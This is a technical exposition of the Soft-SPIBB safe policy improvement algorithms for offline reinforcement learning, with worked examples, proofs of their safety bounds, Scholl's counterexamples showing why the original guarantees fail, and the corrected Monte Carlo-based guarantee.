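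The error-weighted change can exceed the budget ε, as this example shows. Let three actions have estimated values 0, 1 and 5, errors 1, 0.5 and 2, and baseline probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with ε = 1. Action 1 is the first donor and can lose up to 0.5 of its probability mass. Action 3 has the highest score and receives 0.25, which uses 0.75 of the budget and leaves E = 0.25. Action 1 can still lose another 0.25. Action 2 is next, and its own limit is 0.25/(2 × 0.5) = 0.25, so it receives the full 0.25. This uses another 0.375, which brings E to −0.125 and the total error-weighted change to 1.125.

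According to Scholl's thesis, Approx-Soft-SPIBB always produces constrained policies, but this is not quite true of the algorithm as printed. Capping m⁻ again at E/(2e(s,a⁻)) before each recipient fixes this. The four-action example above is unaffected because each donor gives to a single recipient.

### Restarting from the baseline, and the risk of going round in circles

Every improvement step of the greedy method starts from the baseline policy π_b rather than from the previous round's policy, π⁽ⁱ⁾. The constraint measures distance from the baseline, so the whole of ε is available only there. An algorithm that started from π⁽ⁱ⁾ would have to track how much of ε each earlier change had used, and restore some of it whenever a transfer of probability undid one of those changes. Because each step restarts at π_b, the previous policy matters only through its action values, which determine which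 actions lose probability and which gain it.

The drawback is that the new policy may be worse than the one it replaces. Every transfer moves probability from a lower-valued action to a higher-valued one, so under the current action values the new policy scores at least as well as the baseline, but not necessarily as well as the current policy.

The four-action example can be modified to show this. Suppose that in some round the estimated value of action 3 is 2.1 instead of 3. The greedy method then gives action 4 a larger share of the probability taken from action 2, and returns (0, 0, 0.656, 0.344). If the next evaluation estimates action 3 at 3, this policy scores 3.344, but the greedy step starts again from the baseline and returns (0, 0, 0.74, 0.26), which scores only 3.26. If evaluating that policy puts action 3 back at 2.1, the loop repeats forever.

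Nadjahi and colleagues noticed the danger and added an acceptance test. The loop replaces the current policy with the new one only if

Σ_a π⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾(a|s)·Q⁽ⁱ⁾(s,a) ≥ Σ_a π⁽ⁱ⁾(a|s)·Q⁽ⁱ⁾(s,a).

This is the condition of the policy improvement theorem, so the value in M̂ can no longer fall. The value must also converge, because the greedy method can return only finitely many policies. It uses the action values only to order the actions, and the errors, the baseline and ε then determine how much probability it moves. Without the test, the loop must either converge or cycle among these policies.

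The exact version does not need the test because it maximizes over a set that contains the current policy. Scholl's pseudo-code covers a single improvement step and omits the test, so anyone implementing the algorithm from it has to add the test to the surrounding loop.

### The one-step versions

Both algorithms also have a one-step version, which evaluates the baseline in M̂, performs one improvement step and stops. Nadjahi and colleagues considered it because one of their safety theorems requires a policy that does well under the baseline's action values. The first round produces such a policy, though this alone does not settle whether the one-step versions are provably safe. From the second round on, each policy does well under its predecessor's action values instead of the baseline's.

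The one-step version stops after the first round, so it misses any gain that depends on changes in more than one state. Suppose one fuel setting leads to a state worth 6, and another leads to a state worth 5 under the baseline but 9 once the controller handles it better. With γ = 0.95 and no immediate reward, the settings are worth 5.7 and 4.75 in the first round, so the update moves probability towards the first setting. In a second round, the other setting would be worth 8.55, and the update would move probability towards it instead.

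The one-step version in Scholl's software is a slightly different algorithm, which ranks actions by the Monte Carlo estimate instead of the action values computed in M̂.

### Computing time and numerical trouble

Nadjahi and colleagues give the time complexity of one greedy improvement step as O(|S||A|²). Each state has |A| donors, and finding the best recipient for each donor requires checking |A| candidates. Scholl's version sorts the recipients again for every donor, which adds a factor of log |A|. The benchmark with 50 states and 4 actions has at most 800 donor-recipient pairs. Evaluation requires solving 200 linear equations, which takes millions of operations by Gaussian elimination, so the greedy step adds very little to the time of a round.

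The exact version solves a linear program for every state in every round. Scholl found that it took about ten times as long as the other algorithms, on average, and gave results very similar to the greedy version's. The programs are tiny, so much of the extra time is probably the overhead of calling a general-purpose solver dozens of times per round. In the later paper, Scholl and colleagues also describe the exact version as considerably slower without a clear gain in performance.

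The paper and its released code also differ on which solver the 2019 experiments used. The paper names the simplex algorithm, which moves from corner to corner of the permitted region. The code calls the default linear-programming solver in SciPy, the Python numerical library. Scholl found that this default was an interior-point method, which approaches the optimum through the inside of the region. Scholl does not think the difference is fundamental, since both methods solve the same problem and should reach the same maximum. They can return different policies when several are equally good, because an interior-point method may stop at a mixture of the best corners.

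Scholl encountered a more serious problem when trying to include the exact version in new experiments. In most cases the solver ran into numerical difficulties, which Scholl traced to an ill-conditioned matrix, meaning one for which small rounding errors grow into large errors in the solution. Changing the solver did not help. Scholl and colleagues therefore left out the exact version, and all their results for the soft algorithms come from greedy versions.

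Unvisited actions may be one source of the trouble. Their error is infinite, which the greedy method can handle, but a linear program needs finite coefficients, and replacing infinity with a huge number puts the coefficients on very different scales. If that is the cause, one could fix the probabilities of unvisited actions at their baseline values and leave them out of the program without changing which policies are permitted.

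## The original safety guarantee and its proof

The improvement step yields a policy that scores well in the estimated model M̂ and stays within the budget. Nadjahi and colleagues proved two theorems about how much such a policy can lose in the real process. Theorem 1 covers policies that are also advantageous, meaning that their action choices score at least as well as the baseline's in every state. Theorem 2 instead assumes that estimation error grows only slowly from one step to the next. Both proofs start from an exact formula for the difference in value between two policies.

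### The value-gap identity

Write g(s) for the gain from following the new policy π for a single step in state s and then returning to the baseline π_b:

g(s) = Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s))·Q^π_b(s,a).

If the controller keeps following π, it also collects the gain of the next state, discounted by γ, then that of the state after it, and so on. The total is

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) = Σ_s′ d^π(s′|s)·g(s′),

where d^π(s′|s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the process starts in s and follows π. A visit after t steps counts γ^t, so the visits to all states add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95.

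This is the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it by following one trajectory of the new policy and adding up how much better each action is than the baseline's average. The baseline's values of the intermediate states cancel in the sum.

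In state 0, the controller chooses between the two earlier fuel settings, here called A and B, which have no immediate reward and baseline action values of 5.7 and 4.75. A leads to state 1, and B leads to state 2, which is worth 5 under the baseline. The baseline picks each setting half the time, so state 0 is worth 5.225. The new policy always picks B, and in state 2 it takes an action with a baseline value of 9. State 0 is now worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, a gain of 3.325.

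The identity splits this gain by state. In state 0 the new policy loses 0.475, because B has the lower baseline value. In state 2 it gains 4, discounted to 3.8 because the visit comes one step later. The sum is 3.325.

### Theorem 1: constrained and advantageous policies

Let a hat mark values computed in M̂. A policy π is advantageous in M̂ if in every state

Σ_a π(a|s)·Q̂^π_b(s,a) ≥ V̂^π_b(s).

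By the policy improvement theorem, such a policy is at least as good as the baseline in M̂. Theorem 1 carries part of this over to the real process. If π is advantageous in M̂ and also constrained, with e_Q as the error function, then with probability at least 1 − δ it satisfies, in every state,

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −εV_max/(1 − γ).

The proof splits the one-step gain into an estimate and an error:

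g(s) = Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s))·Q̂^π_b(s,a) + Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s))·(Q^π_b(s,a) − Q̂^π_b(s,a)).

The first sum is the one-step gain in M̂, which is at least zero because π is advantageous. The second sum is the estimation error, which the budget keeps between −εV_max and εV_max. (This step requires e_Q to cover values computed in M̂, and Scholl disputes that it does.) Hence g(s) ≥ −εV_max in every state, and the identity sums these one-step gains with a total weight of 1/(1 − γ).

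With γ = 0.95, the theorem bounds the loss by 20εV_max. No policy can lose more than 2V_max, so the bound is trivial unless ε is below 0.1.

### Why the baseline's values are enough

The algorithm uses the data to choose π, and it tends to choose policies whose estimated values are too high by chance. An error bound for the value of π would therefore have to hold for every policy the algorithm might have chosen. With 50 states and 4 actions, there are 4^50 deterministic policies. For e_Q at δ = 0.05, a union bound over all of them would increase the logarithm inside the error function from 9 to 78.

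Theorem 1 avoids this because its proof uses no estimate of the value of π. The new policy enters the proof only through the change π − π_b, which is known exactly, and the visits d^π, which are unknown but never negative and have a known total. The only estimates in the proof are the baseline's action values. Because the baseline was fixed before the data were collected, it is enough to bound 200 numbers.

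For the same reason the proof doesn't need accurate transition probabilities, and the 2^|S| term of e_P does not appear. The guarantee for Π_b-SPIBB does contain it. Laroche and colleagues proved a tolerance of

(4V_max/(1 − γ))·√( (2/N_∧)·log( 2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ ) ),

minus whatever improvement the policy shows in M̂. This grows with 1/(1 − γ) at the same rate as the bound in Theorem 1, for a fixed V_max. But their proof compares the value of the optimised policy in the real process with its value in M̂, and for that it has to bound the error in whole transition distributions. In return, their guarantee covers the policy that full policy iteration arrives at, whereas Theorem 1 in general covers only the first round.

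### Why Theorem 1 stops after one round

Nadjahi and colleagues apply Theorem 1 only to the one-step versions of their algorithms and do not explain why. Scholl attributes the restriction to the later rounds' use of the previous policy's action values instead of the baseline's. A policy that scores well under the previous policy's values may score poorly under the baseline's.

In the example with two fuel settings, the second round moves probability towards B. If there is enough data for the budget to permit the whole move, the resulting policy raises the value of state 0 in M̂ from 5.225 to 8.55. But the policy is not advantageous, because its choice in state 0 is worth only 4.75 under the baseline's action values. Nadjahi and colleagues note that every advantageous policy is an improvement in M̂, but the converse is not always true.

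Such a policy can be worse than the baseline even if every estimate of the baseline's action values is exactly right. Suppose that in the real process, setting B leads to state 2 only 10% of the time, and otherwise to a third state that is worth 5 under both policies. B's baseline value is still 4.75, as M̂ estimates. But under the new policy, state 0 is worth 0.95 × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5) = 5.13, which is less than the baseline's 5.225. Choosing B in state 0 brings a guaranteed loss there in exchange for a gain in state 2, which the process reaches less often than M̂ predicts.

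A guarantee for later rounds can either require policies to remain advantageous or account for errors in the transition probabilities. Nadjahi and colleagues thought the first option was too conservative. They reported that they could not prove a more general bound for policies constrained with e_Q, so they used e_P instead.

### Assumption 1

Theorem 2 applies to any policy that is constrained with e_P, but it requires Assumption 1: there is a constant κ < 1/γ such that, for every state-action pair,

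Σ_s′,a′ e_P(s′,a′)·π_b(a′|s′)·P(s′|s,a) ≤ κ·e_P(s,a).

The product π_b(a′|s′)·P(s′|s,a) is the probability that (s′,a′) follows (s,a) under the baseline policy, so the left side is the expected error at the next pair, as Scholl points out. The assumption limits how much the error may grow, on average, from one step to the next.

With γ = 0.95, κ must be below 1.053, so the expected error can rise by at most about 5% per step. Because e_P is a constant divided by √N(s,a), this condition depends only on the counts. If all the pairs that can follow (s,a) had the same count, that count would have to be more than γ²N(s,a), or about 90% of N(s,a). For a pair with 1,000 records, each successor would need more than 902.

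In a process that never ends, such as a turbine in continuous operation, κ must also be at least 1. The pair with the most records has the smallest error, so the expected error at the next pair is at least as large. This leaves a narrow range from 1 to 1.053. In tasks that end, κ can be smaller, because no error follows the final step.

Scholl found no justification for the assumption in the 2019 paper, and showed that it fails in general.

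### Lemma 1: how errors accumulate

The purpose of Assumption 1 is to bound the error in the new policy's own action values. For any constrained policy, Lemma 1 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every pair at once,

|Q^π(s,a) − Q̂^π(s,a)| ≤ ( e_P(s,a)/(1 − κγ) + γε/((1 − γ)(1 − κγ)) )·V_max.

To see where this comes from, write E(s,a) for the error on the left, divided by V_max. An action value is an immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so its error has three sources. The estimated reward can be off by e_P(s,a)·R_max. The wrong distribution over next states adds at most γ·e_P(s,a)·V_max. With V_max = R_max/(1 − γ), these two add up to e_P(s,a)·V_max. The third source is the error that already exists at the next pair. Together they give

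E(s,a) ≤ e_P(s,a) + γ·Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)·Σ_a′ π(a′|s′)·E(s′,a′).

Suppose for a moment that π is the baseline. Applying the inequality repeatedly adds the expected e_P of the next pair times γ, that of the pair after it times γ², and so on. By Assumption 1, the expected e_P after t steps is at most κ^t·e_P(s,a). The total is then at most

e_P(s,a)·(1 + κγ + (κγ)² + …) = e_P(s,a)/(1 − κγ).

The series converges only if κγ is below 1, which is the condition κ < 1/γ. The errors may therefore grow from one step to the next, as long as discounting shrinks them faster. With γ = 0.95, the sum is 20 times e_P(s,a) if κ = 1, and 400 times if κ = 1.05.

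The new policy chooses its actions differently from the baseline, so it may reach pairs with larger errors. The budget limits this effect. In any state, the average e_P under π exceeds the average under π_b by at most

Σ_a e_P(s,a)·|π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

An excess of ε at one step causes further errors at later steps, and the same series bounds their sum by ε/(1 − κγ). A new excess can arise at every future step, which contributes the factor γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) and gives the second term of Lemma 1.

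Nadjahi and colleagues prove the lemma by induction. They start with both sets of action values at zero, repeatedly update one with the true process and the other with M̂, and show that the bound still holds after each update. The updates converge to Q^π and Q̂^π, so the bound holds for these too.

### Theorem 2: the full bound

Under Assumption 1, every policy that is constrained with e_P satisfies, in every state and with probability at least 1 − δ,

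V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ V̂^π(s) − V̂^π_b(s) − 2·‖d^π_b(·|s) − d̂^π_b(·|s)‖₁·V_max − (1 + γ)/((1 − γ)²(1 − κγ))·εV_max.

The bound is the improvement that π achieves in M̂ minus two terms. The first term accounts for errors in how often the baseline visits each state. Its double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all states. The second term accounts for errors in the new policy's action values.

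The proof uses the value-gap identity with the roles of the two policies exchanged:

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) = Σ_s′ d^π_b(s′|s)·Σ_a (π(a|s′) − π_b(a|s′))·Q^π(s′,a).

Here the visit counts are for the baseline and the action values are for the new policy. The same equation holds in M̂, with hats on every value and visit count. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves two differences to bound.

The difference in visits is multiplied by a weighted sum of action values, Σ_a (π − π_b)·Q̂^π, whose magnitude is at most 2V_max, which gives the first deduction. Lemma 1 bounds the difference in action values. Its first term, multiplied by the policy change and summed over actions, is at most ε/(1 − κγ). Its second term is the same for every action, and the policy change in a state sums to at most 2, so this term contributes at most 2γε/((1 − γ)(1 − κγ)). The sum of these two bounds, multiplied by the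 total number of discounted visits, 1/(1 − γ), gives the second deduction.

Scholl, both alone and with colleagues, restates the theorem with two changes. The visitation term is added instead of subtracted, and it compares the two policies' visits in the real process instead of the baseline's visits in the real process and in M̂. The proof supports only the original version. The original term is subtracted because it measures an error in the model, and a larger error cannot strengthen the guarantee.

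This term does not contain ε, so a smaller budget doesn't reduce it. At ε = 0 the new policy is the baseline and the true difference in value is zero, but the full term is still subtracted in the theorem's bound. This is because the factor of 2V_max allows for a complete change of policy in every state. If the proof used the actual size of the change, the term would shrink to zero as ε does.

Nadjahi and colleagues also bound the difference in visits, by

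(1/(1 − γ))·√( (2/N(s))·log( 2^|S| / δ ) ),

where N(s) is the number of recorded transitions from s. With 50 states, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, a state with 1,000 records could then lose up to 11V_max through this term. About 30,000 records would bring it down to 2V_max. Even this bound is doubtful. It relies on an inequality for the observed frequencies of independent draws, whereas M̂ derives its visit counts from transitions recorded in many different states.

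The last term is far larger. For γ = 0.95 and κ = 1 its constant is

1.95/(0.05² × 0.05) = 15,600,

so the deduction is 15,600εV_max, against a maximum loss of 20εV_max in Theorem 1. For a process that never ends this is the best case, and at κ = 1.05 the constant is 312,000. Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ) and is weaker in this respect than the one for SPIBB. Their defence is that it allows a search over more policies, if one uses tighter error functions.

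At κ = 1, the last term alone exceeds the largest possible loss, 2V_max, unless ε is below about 0.00013. In the problem with 50 states and 4 actions, with δ = 0.05, an ε that small allows a complete switch from one action to another only if the log contains about 21 billion records of each.

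## Why the original guarantee does not hold

Of the two theorems, only Theorem 2 covers the full algorithms. It depends on Assumption 1, which lets the expected error grow by at most a factor of κ per step, with κ below 1/γ. The appendix of the 2019 paper by Nadjahi and colleagues refers to a discussion of this assumption in the main text, but the main text contains none. Scholl proved in a 2021 thesis that the assumption does not hold in general. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, January 2022) contains a shorter version of the proof. Both works also describe an error in the proof of Theorem 1, which was supposed to cover the one-step versions. As a result, none of the 2019 algorithms has a valid safety proof.

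Assumption 1 can fail even when the log contains many records of a pair. The log must then also contain many records of whatever came next, but these may be spread over many different pairs, so that each has only a few.

### A pair missing from the log

Suppose the log contains the pair (s,a) but not a pair (s′,a′) that can follow it. The error e_P is infinite at (s′,a′), and this pair has a positive probability of coming next, so the expected error at the next pair is also infinite. The error at (s,a) is finite, so no κ can satisfy the inequality.

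The probability of reaching the missing pair can be arbitrarily small, and missing pairs are common. If a controller tries some fuel setting 2% of the time in a state, and the log contains 100 visits to that state, the setting has a 13% chance of being missing from the log there. Scholl reports that some reachable pair was missing in almost every run of the thesis's experiments, except when the datasets were large enough to cover all reachable pairs.

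Changing the error function is an easier repair than collecting data until every possible pair has appeared. An error of 2 is valid for a pair without data, for both rewards and transition probabilities, so Scholl defines a function e′_P that equals e_P for pairs in the log and 2 for all others.

This handles the missing pairs quite well. If the log contains 1,000 records of (s,a) and (s′,a′) never followed, then with 95% confidence the probability that it follows is below 0.3%, so (s′,a′) adds less than 0.006 to the expected next error. This hardly matters in the problem with 50 states and 4 actions, where e_P for a pair with 1,000 records is 0.29 at δ = 1. But Assumption 1 also fails when every pair is in the log.

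### A state whose visits split among many successors

In Scholl's counterexample, state 0 has a single action, which leads to each of n end states with probability 1/n. Let N be the number of visits to state 0 in the log, and let N_i ≥ 1 be the number of visits to end state i. Every visit to state 0 leads to exactly one end state, so N₁ + … + N_n = N. The error is c/√N at state 0 and c/√N_i at end state i, with the same constant c.

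The expected error at the next step is then at least √n times the current error:

(1/n)·Σ_i c/√N_i ≥ √n · c/√N.

The 2022 papers prove this with Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a function with the function of the average. The function 1/x is convex for positive x, so an average of reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average:

(1/n)·Σ_i 1/√N_i ≥ 1 / ( (1/n)·Σ_i √N_i ).

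The square root is concave, so an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average:

(1/n)·Σ_i √N_i ≤ √( (1/n)·Σ_i N_i ) = √(N/n).

Putting this upper limit into the denominator above gives a lower limit of 1/√(N/n) = √n/√N, and multiplying by c gives the claim. (The thesis reaches the same result by calculus. It minimises the left side over all ways of dividing N visits and finds the minimum at the equal split.)

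With n = 4 and N = 100, suppose each end state has 25 visits. The error is c/10 at state 0 and c/5 at every end state, so it doubles in one step. With γ = 0.95, Assumption 1 allows it to grow by a factor of less than 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If the visits are split unevenly, as 40, 30, 20 and 10, the factor rises to 2.2. The factor depends only on the proportions of the split, so it is at least 2 however large the log is.

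Capping every error at 2, rather than only those of missing pairs, would not help either. At δ = 0.05, the errors in this example are 0.42 and 0.84, so the cap would not change them.

Assumption 1 fails whenever √n is greater than 1/γ. Two end states are enough for any γ above 0.707, and γ = 0.5 requires five, so there is a counterexample for every discount factor. The choice of δ does not matter because it only affects c, which cancels. The weaker assumption that the inequality holds with high probability over datasets also fails, because the inequality is false for every log that contains all the end states.

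Scholl points out that the n states can each have a single action that leads back to state 0, instead of being end states. The process then never ends, and the visits divide in the same way. This answers the possible objection that an end state has no error to count because nothing happens after it.

Nor do the successors have to be equally likely. Suppose they have probabilities p₁, …, p_n, the log matches these probabilities, and nothing else leads to the same successors. Successor i then has p_i·N records, and the error grows by a factor of

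Σ_i p_i·√N/√(p_i·N) = Σ_i √p_i.

If one successor follows 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, the factor is 0.995 + 0.1 = 1.095, which is already too large for γ = 0.95. The baseline's choice of actions also divides the visits. If a pair always leads to a state where the baseline takes four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the factor is 1.94. This is a problem for the theory because an algorithm can learn about alternatives only if the baseline varies its actions.

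In many processes, other states also lead to the same successors, which raises the successors' counts and lowers the factor. Scholl describes the critical case as a state-action pair that is the only way to reach many other pairs.

### Testing the assumption on random processes

Scholl tested whether the assumption also fails outside purpose-built examples, using Random MDPs, the benchmark that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. The benchmark generates a new process each time, with 50 states, 4 actions, and four possible next states for every state-action pair. Because the process is generated, the true transition probabilities needed to compute the left side of the inequality are known. Scholl varied the size of the log and the baseline's performance, on a scale where 0 is uniformly random choice and 1 is optimal. For each combination, Scholl counted the state-action pairs that violated the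 inequality for every κ below 1/γ.

With the original e_P and γ = 0.95, the inequality failed for every pair, unless the baseline was very weak (0.1 on the scale) and the log had at least 200 trajectories. In that case the number of failures fell slowly to about 50, a quarter of all pairs. (The thesis prints e′_P here, apparently by mistake, since it goes on to contrast these results with those for e′_P.)

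Far fewer pairs failed with e′_P, and the number fell further with stronger baselines and larger logs. But even with 10,000 trajectories, five times as many as in the largest log of the 2019 experiments, at least 30 pairs failed. Scholl also tried γ = 0.7, which allows the error to grow by up to 43% per step. On the random seed shown in the thesis, at least 10 pairs failed at every log size and baseline strength. Scholl advises against reading much into the exact numbers, because a single failing pair violates the assumption.

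In their 2022 papers, Scholl and colleagues report that they found no baseline and dataset on the same benchmark that satisfied the assumption for all pairs at any discount factor above 0.6. At γ = 0.6, the assumption allows the error to grow by up to 67% per step, whereas the benchmark uses γ = 0.95. They searched only samples, so exceptions may exist, but the result makes the assumption a poor basis for a guarantee on this benchmark.

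### Hoeffding's inequality and the estimated model

Theorem 1 does not use Assumption 1. Its proof instead uses e_Q to bound the error in the baseline's action values computed in the estimated model M̂. Nadjahi and colleagues derive that bound from Hoeffding's inequality.

The inequality applies only to averages of independent, bounded quantities, such as independent returns observed after action a in state s. An action value computed from M̂ is instead part of the solution to a system of linear equations, which contain the estimated rewards and transition probabilities of every state-action pair that the baseline can reach from (s,a). The value therefore depends on the data for all those pairs, but N(s,a) counts only the data for (s,a).

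A log of four episodes illustrates the difference. Action a in state s always leads to state s′, where the episode ends with a reward of 0 or 1. Two episodes passed through (s,a) and ended with a reward of 1. The other two reached s′ by another route and ended with a reward of 0. With γ = 0.95, the average return observed after (s,a) is 0.95. The model pools all four records at s′ and estimates an average reward of 0.5 there, which gives (s,a) a value of 0.475. This value isn't an average of independent returns from (s,a), though it may well be the better estimate because it uses more data.

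The bound is false in general. Scholl and colleagues leave this open, saying only that they do not know how to apply Hoeffding's inequality to the model's values. For example, suppose a turbine earns a reward of 1 per step and has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, which ends the run. With γ = 0.99, V_max is 100 and the true value of running the turbine is 50.25. The operator restarts the turbine after each shutdown, and the log contains 10,000 steps. The model estimates the shutdown probability from the number of shutdowns, which is about 100.

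For two states, one action and δ = 0.05, e_Q is 0.0296. The model's value should therefore be within 2.96 of the true value in at least 95% of such logs. But it is that close only if the log has between 89 and 112 shutdowns, which happens in about 77% of logs. The error function treats the 10,000 records as 10,000 independent observations of the return, but the log contains only about 100 complete runs.

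This example disproves the error bound that the proof of Theorem 1 relies on. It does not disprove the theorem's conclusion, because the turbine has only one action and so no policy can do worse than the baseline. A different proof might still establish Theorem 1 as stated.

### Why the one-step versions lose their guarantee too

The proof of Theorem 1 requires the new policy to score at least as well as the baseline under the estimate of the baseline's action values, and that estimate to be within e_Q·V_max of the true values.

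The one-step versions choose actions using the model's values, so they meet the requirement on the policy but lack a valid error bound. Replacing the model's values in the proof with averages of independent returns makes the error bound valid, but the policy may then no longer score well enough to meet the requirement.

For example, suppose state s in the log of four episodes also offers an action b, whose estimated value is 0.7 by both methods. The one-step version moves probability from a to b because the model's estimate for a is only 0.475. But the average observed return for a is 0.95, so by that measure the change makes the policy worse than the baseline. Scholl proposes using the average of observed returns, the Monte Carlo estimate, for both purposes, which requires changing the algorithm as well as the theorem.

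### What the finding refutes

Theorem 2's bound still follows if Assumption 1 holds for a particular process, baseline and log. The assumption holds, for example, when a deterministic process runs in a loop and the baseline always takes the same action in each state, because every state-action pair on the loop then has nearly the same count and the error barely changes from step to step. However, the assumption involves the true transition probabilities, which the operator of a real system does not know, so the operator cannot check it directly even where it holds.

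The counterexample with n end states refutes the assumption but does not show any harm. It has only one action, so the only possible policy is the baseline and the loss is zero. The test on Random MDPs counted violations of an inequality and did not measure policy performance. Scholl and colleagues call the soft algorithms "not provably safe", meaning that the published proofs do not establish safety. They do not claim that the algorithms are dangerous, and the algorithms were quite safe in experiments.

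The proof of Theorem 2 needs Assumption 1 only to limit the discounted sum of expected errors from a pair onward to 1/(1 − κγ) times the pair's own error. If missing pairs have an error of 2, all errors are finite and above zero, so the sum is always at most K times the pair's own error for some number K. The proof still works with K in place of 1/(1 − κγ), so Scholl goes a little too far in concluding that Assumption 1 has no easy fix and that Theorem 2 therefore has no easy workaround.

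In the version of the counterexample where four states lead back to state 0, the error doubles on one step and halves on the next. With γ = 0.95 and equal visits to the four states, K is about 30, compared with 20 when the error stays constant. So the errors do not necessarily become very large when Assumption 1 fails.

But this repair has little practical value. K depends on the unknown transition probabilities and can be very large when well-recorded pairs lead to rare ones. Even at K = 20, the repaired bound is as weak as the original at κ = 1.

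### Who had repeated the safety claim

The 2019 paper's abstract calls the method provably safe without qualification, but its introduction says that the guarantees hold under some assumptions. Scholl and colleagues name two works from 2020 that repeated the claim of safety.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, by Simão and by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, keeps the qualification "under some assumptions" but does not say what they are. It also states safety bounds for Soft-SPIBB when the baseline has to be estimated from the log. Its theorem takes any algorithm with a safety guarantee for a known baseline and extends that guarantee to an estimated one, increasing the tolerance and the failure probability to allow for estimation errors. The bounds for Soft-SPIBB therefore depend on the 2019 proofs being correct. The theorem's application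 to Π_b-SPIBB is unaffected, because the guarantee for that algorithm uses neither Assumption 1 nor the faulty bound on action values.

The other is *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Leurent, 2020), a doctoral thesis defended in October 2020, about six months before Scholl submitted the thesis that reports the errors.

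## The corrected guarantee and the algorithm that satisfies it

Scholl's correction keeps the structure of the proof of Theorem 1 but estimates the baseline's action values from returns the baseline collected instead of from the estimated model M̂.

### Averages of observed returns

Suppose the log contains n occasions on which the baseline took action a in state s, and let G₁, …, G_n be the returns observed from those moments on. The Monte Carlo estimate is their average:

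Q_MC(s,a) = (G₁ + … + G_n)/n.

Each return has expectation Q^π_b(s,a), because the baseline also chose every later action. If the returns are independent and none is larger than G_max in magnitude, Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. The derivation of e_Q then works as intended. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state-action pair satisfies

|Q^π_b(s,a) − Q_MC(s,a)| ≤ e_Q(s,a)·G_max.

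Only returns for the same state-action pair have to be independent. The union bound over pairs holds even when returns for different pairs are dependent, so a trajectory may contribute one return to every pair it passes through.

The bound needs G_max because Nadjahi and colleagues define V_max as the maximum of the value function, which is an expected return, and a single return can be larger. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability and then the run ends. Its value is 0, but its returns are 1 and −1. With V_max = 0, the old bound would imply that the average of sampled returns always equals the true value. Setting V_max to R_max/(1 − γ) also works, because this limits single returns as well, but G_max can be much smaller. In a task whose only reward is a 1 at the end, G_max is 1, while R_max/(1 − γ) is 20 at γ = 0.95.

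### The corrected theorem and its proof

A policy π is advantageous under the Monte Carlo estimate if in every state

Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s))·Q_MC(s,a) ≥ 0.

Scholl proves that if π meets this condition, is constrained with e_Q and budget ε, and the returns for each pair are independent, then

Pr_D( V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −εG_max/(1 − γ) for every state s ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof follows that of Theorem 1, with Q_MC in place of the model's values:

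1. By the value-gap identity, V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) is the sum over states s′ of d^π(s′|s)·g(s′), where g(s′) is the one-step gain in s′.
2. Split that one-step gain into an estimate and an error: g(s′) = Σ_a (π − π_b)·Q_MC + Σ_a (π − π_b)·(Q^π_b − Q_MC), with every term taken at (s′,a). The first sum is at least zero because π is advantageous.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the Monte Carlo estimates are within e_Q·G_max of the true values. The second sum is then at least −Σ_a |π − π_b|·e_Q·G_max, which the budget keeps at or above −εG_max.
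4. So g(s′) ≥ −εG_max in every state. The discounted visits are never negative and add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives the bound.

Step 3 relies on a single event that covers all pairs, so the guarantee holds for all starting states at once. Nadjahi and colleagues did the last step with matrix norms, using a form of Hölder's inequality that Scholl considers questionable. Scholl proves the special case that the argument needs. The step requires only that the visits are non-negative and have a known total when it is written as sums.

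The bound is negative, so the theorem never promises an improvement. It could not do so for every baseline, since the baseline may already be optimal. Scholl does find a small gain, though. Step 2 discards the first sum in every state, but a process that starts in s visits s at least once, at the very start. One can therefore keep that state's share:

V^π(s) − V^π_b(s) ≥ −εG_max/(1 − γ) + Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s))·Q_MC(s,a).

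The extra term is easy to compute once π is known. Keeping the shares of other states would require a lower bound on how often π visits them, and that frequency depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

### When the returns are independent

If every trajectory ends, independence is easy to get by using at most one return per trajectory for each pair. Scholl requires only that two returns for a pair never come from the same episode, but the return kept should also be the one from the first visit. Keeping the last visit can bias the estimate. In the earlier example of a turbine that earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, the last record of every run is the one just before the shutdown. Its return is therefore exactly 1, whereas the true value at γ = 0.99 is 50.25. First visits avoid this bias because whether a visit is the first doesn't depend on what happens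 afterwards.

The count in e_Q must then be the number of returns used, not the number of records. If the turbine's log has about 10,000 records from 100 complete runs, the margin at δ = 0.05 is 29.6, whereas counting records would give 2.96. The average of 100 first-visit returns has a standard deviation of about 2.9 here, so its error would often exceed 2.96 but should stay well within 29.6.

A second visit in the same trajectory breaks independence because the later return is part of the earlier one. If the process comes back to the same pair after h steps, then

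G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(h−1)·r_{t+h−1} + γ^h·G_{t+h}.

Given the revisit, the Markov property makes the earlier rewards independent of G_{t+h}, so all the dependence between the two returns comes from the last term of G_t, γ^h G_{t+h}. If both returns have the same variance, their correlation is γ^h. If a state-action pair recurs at every step and γ = 0.95, neighbouring returns have a correlation of 0.95, and a hundred of them contain far less information than a hundred separate trials.

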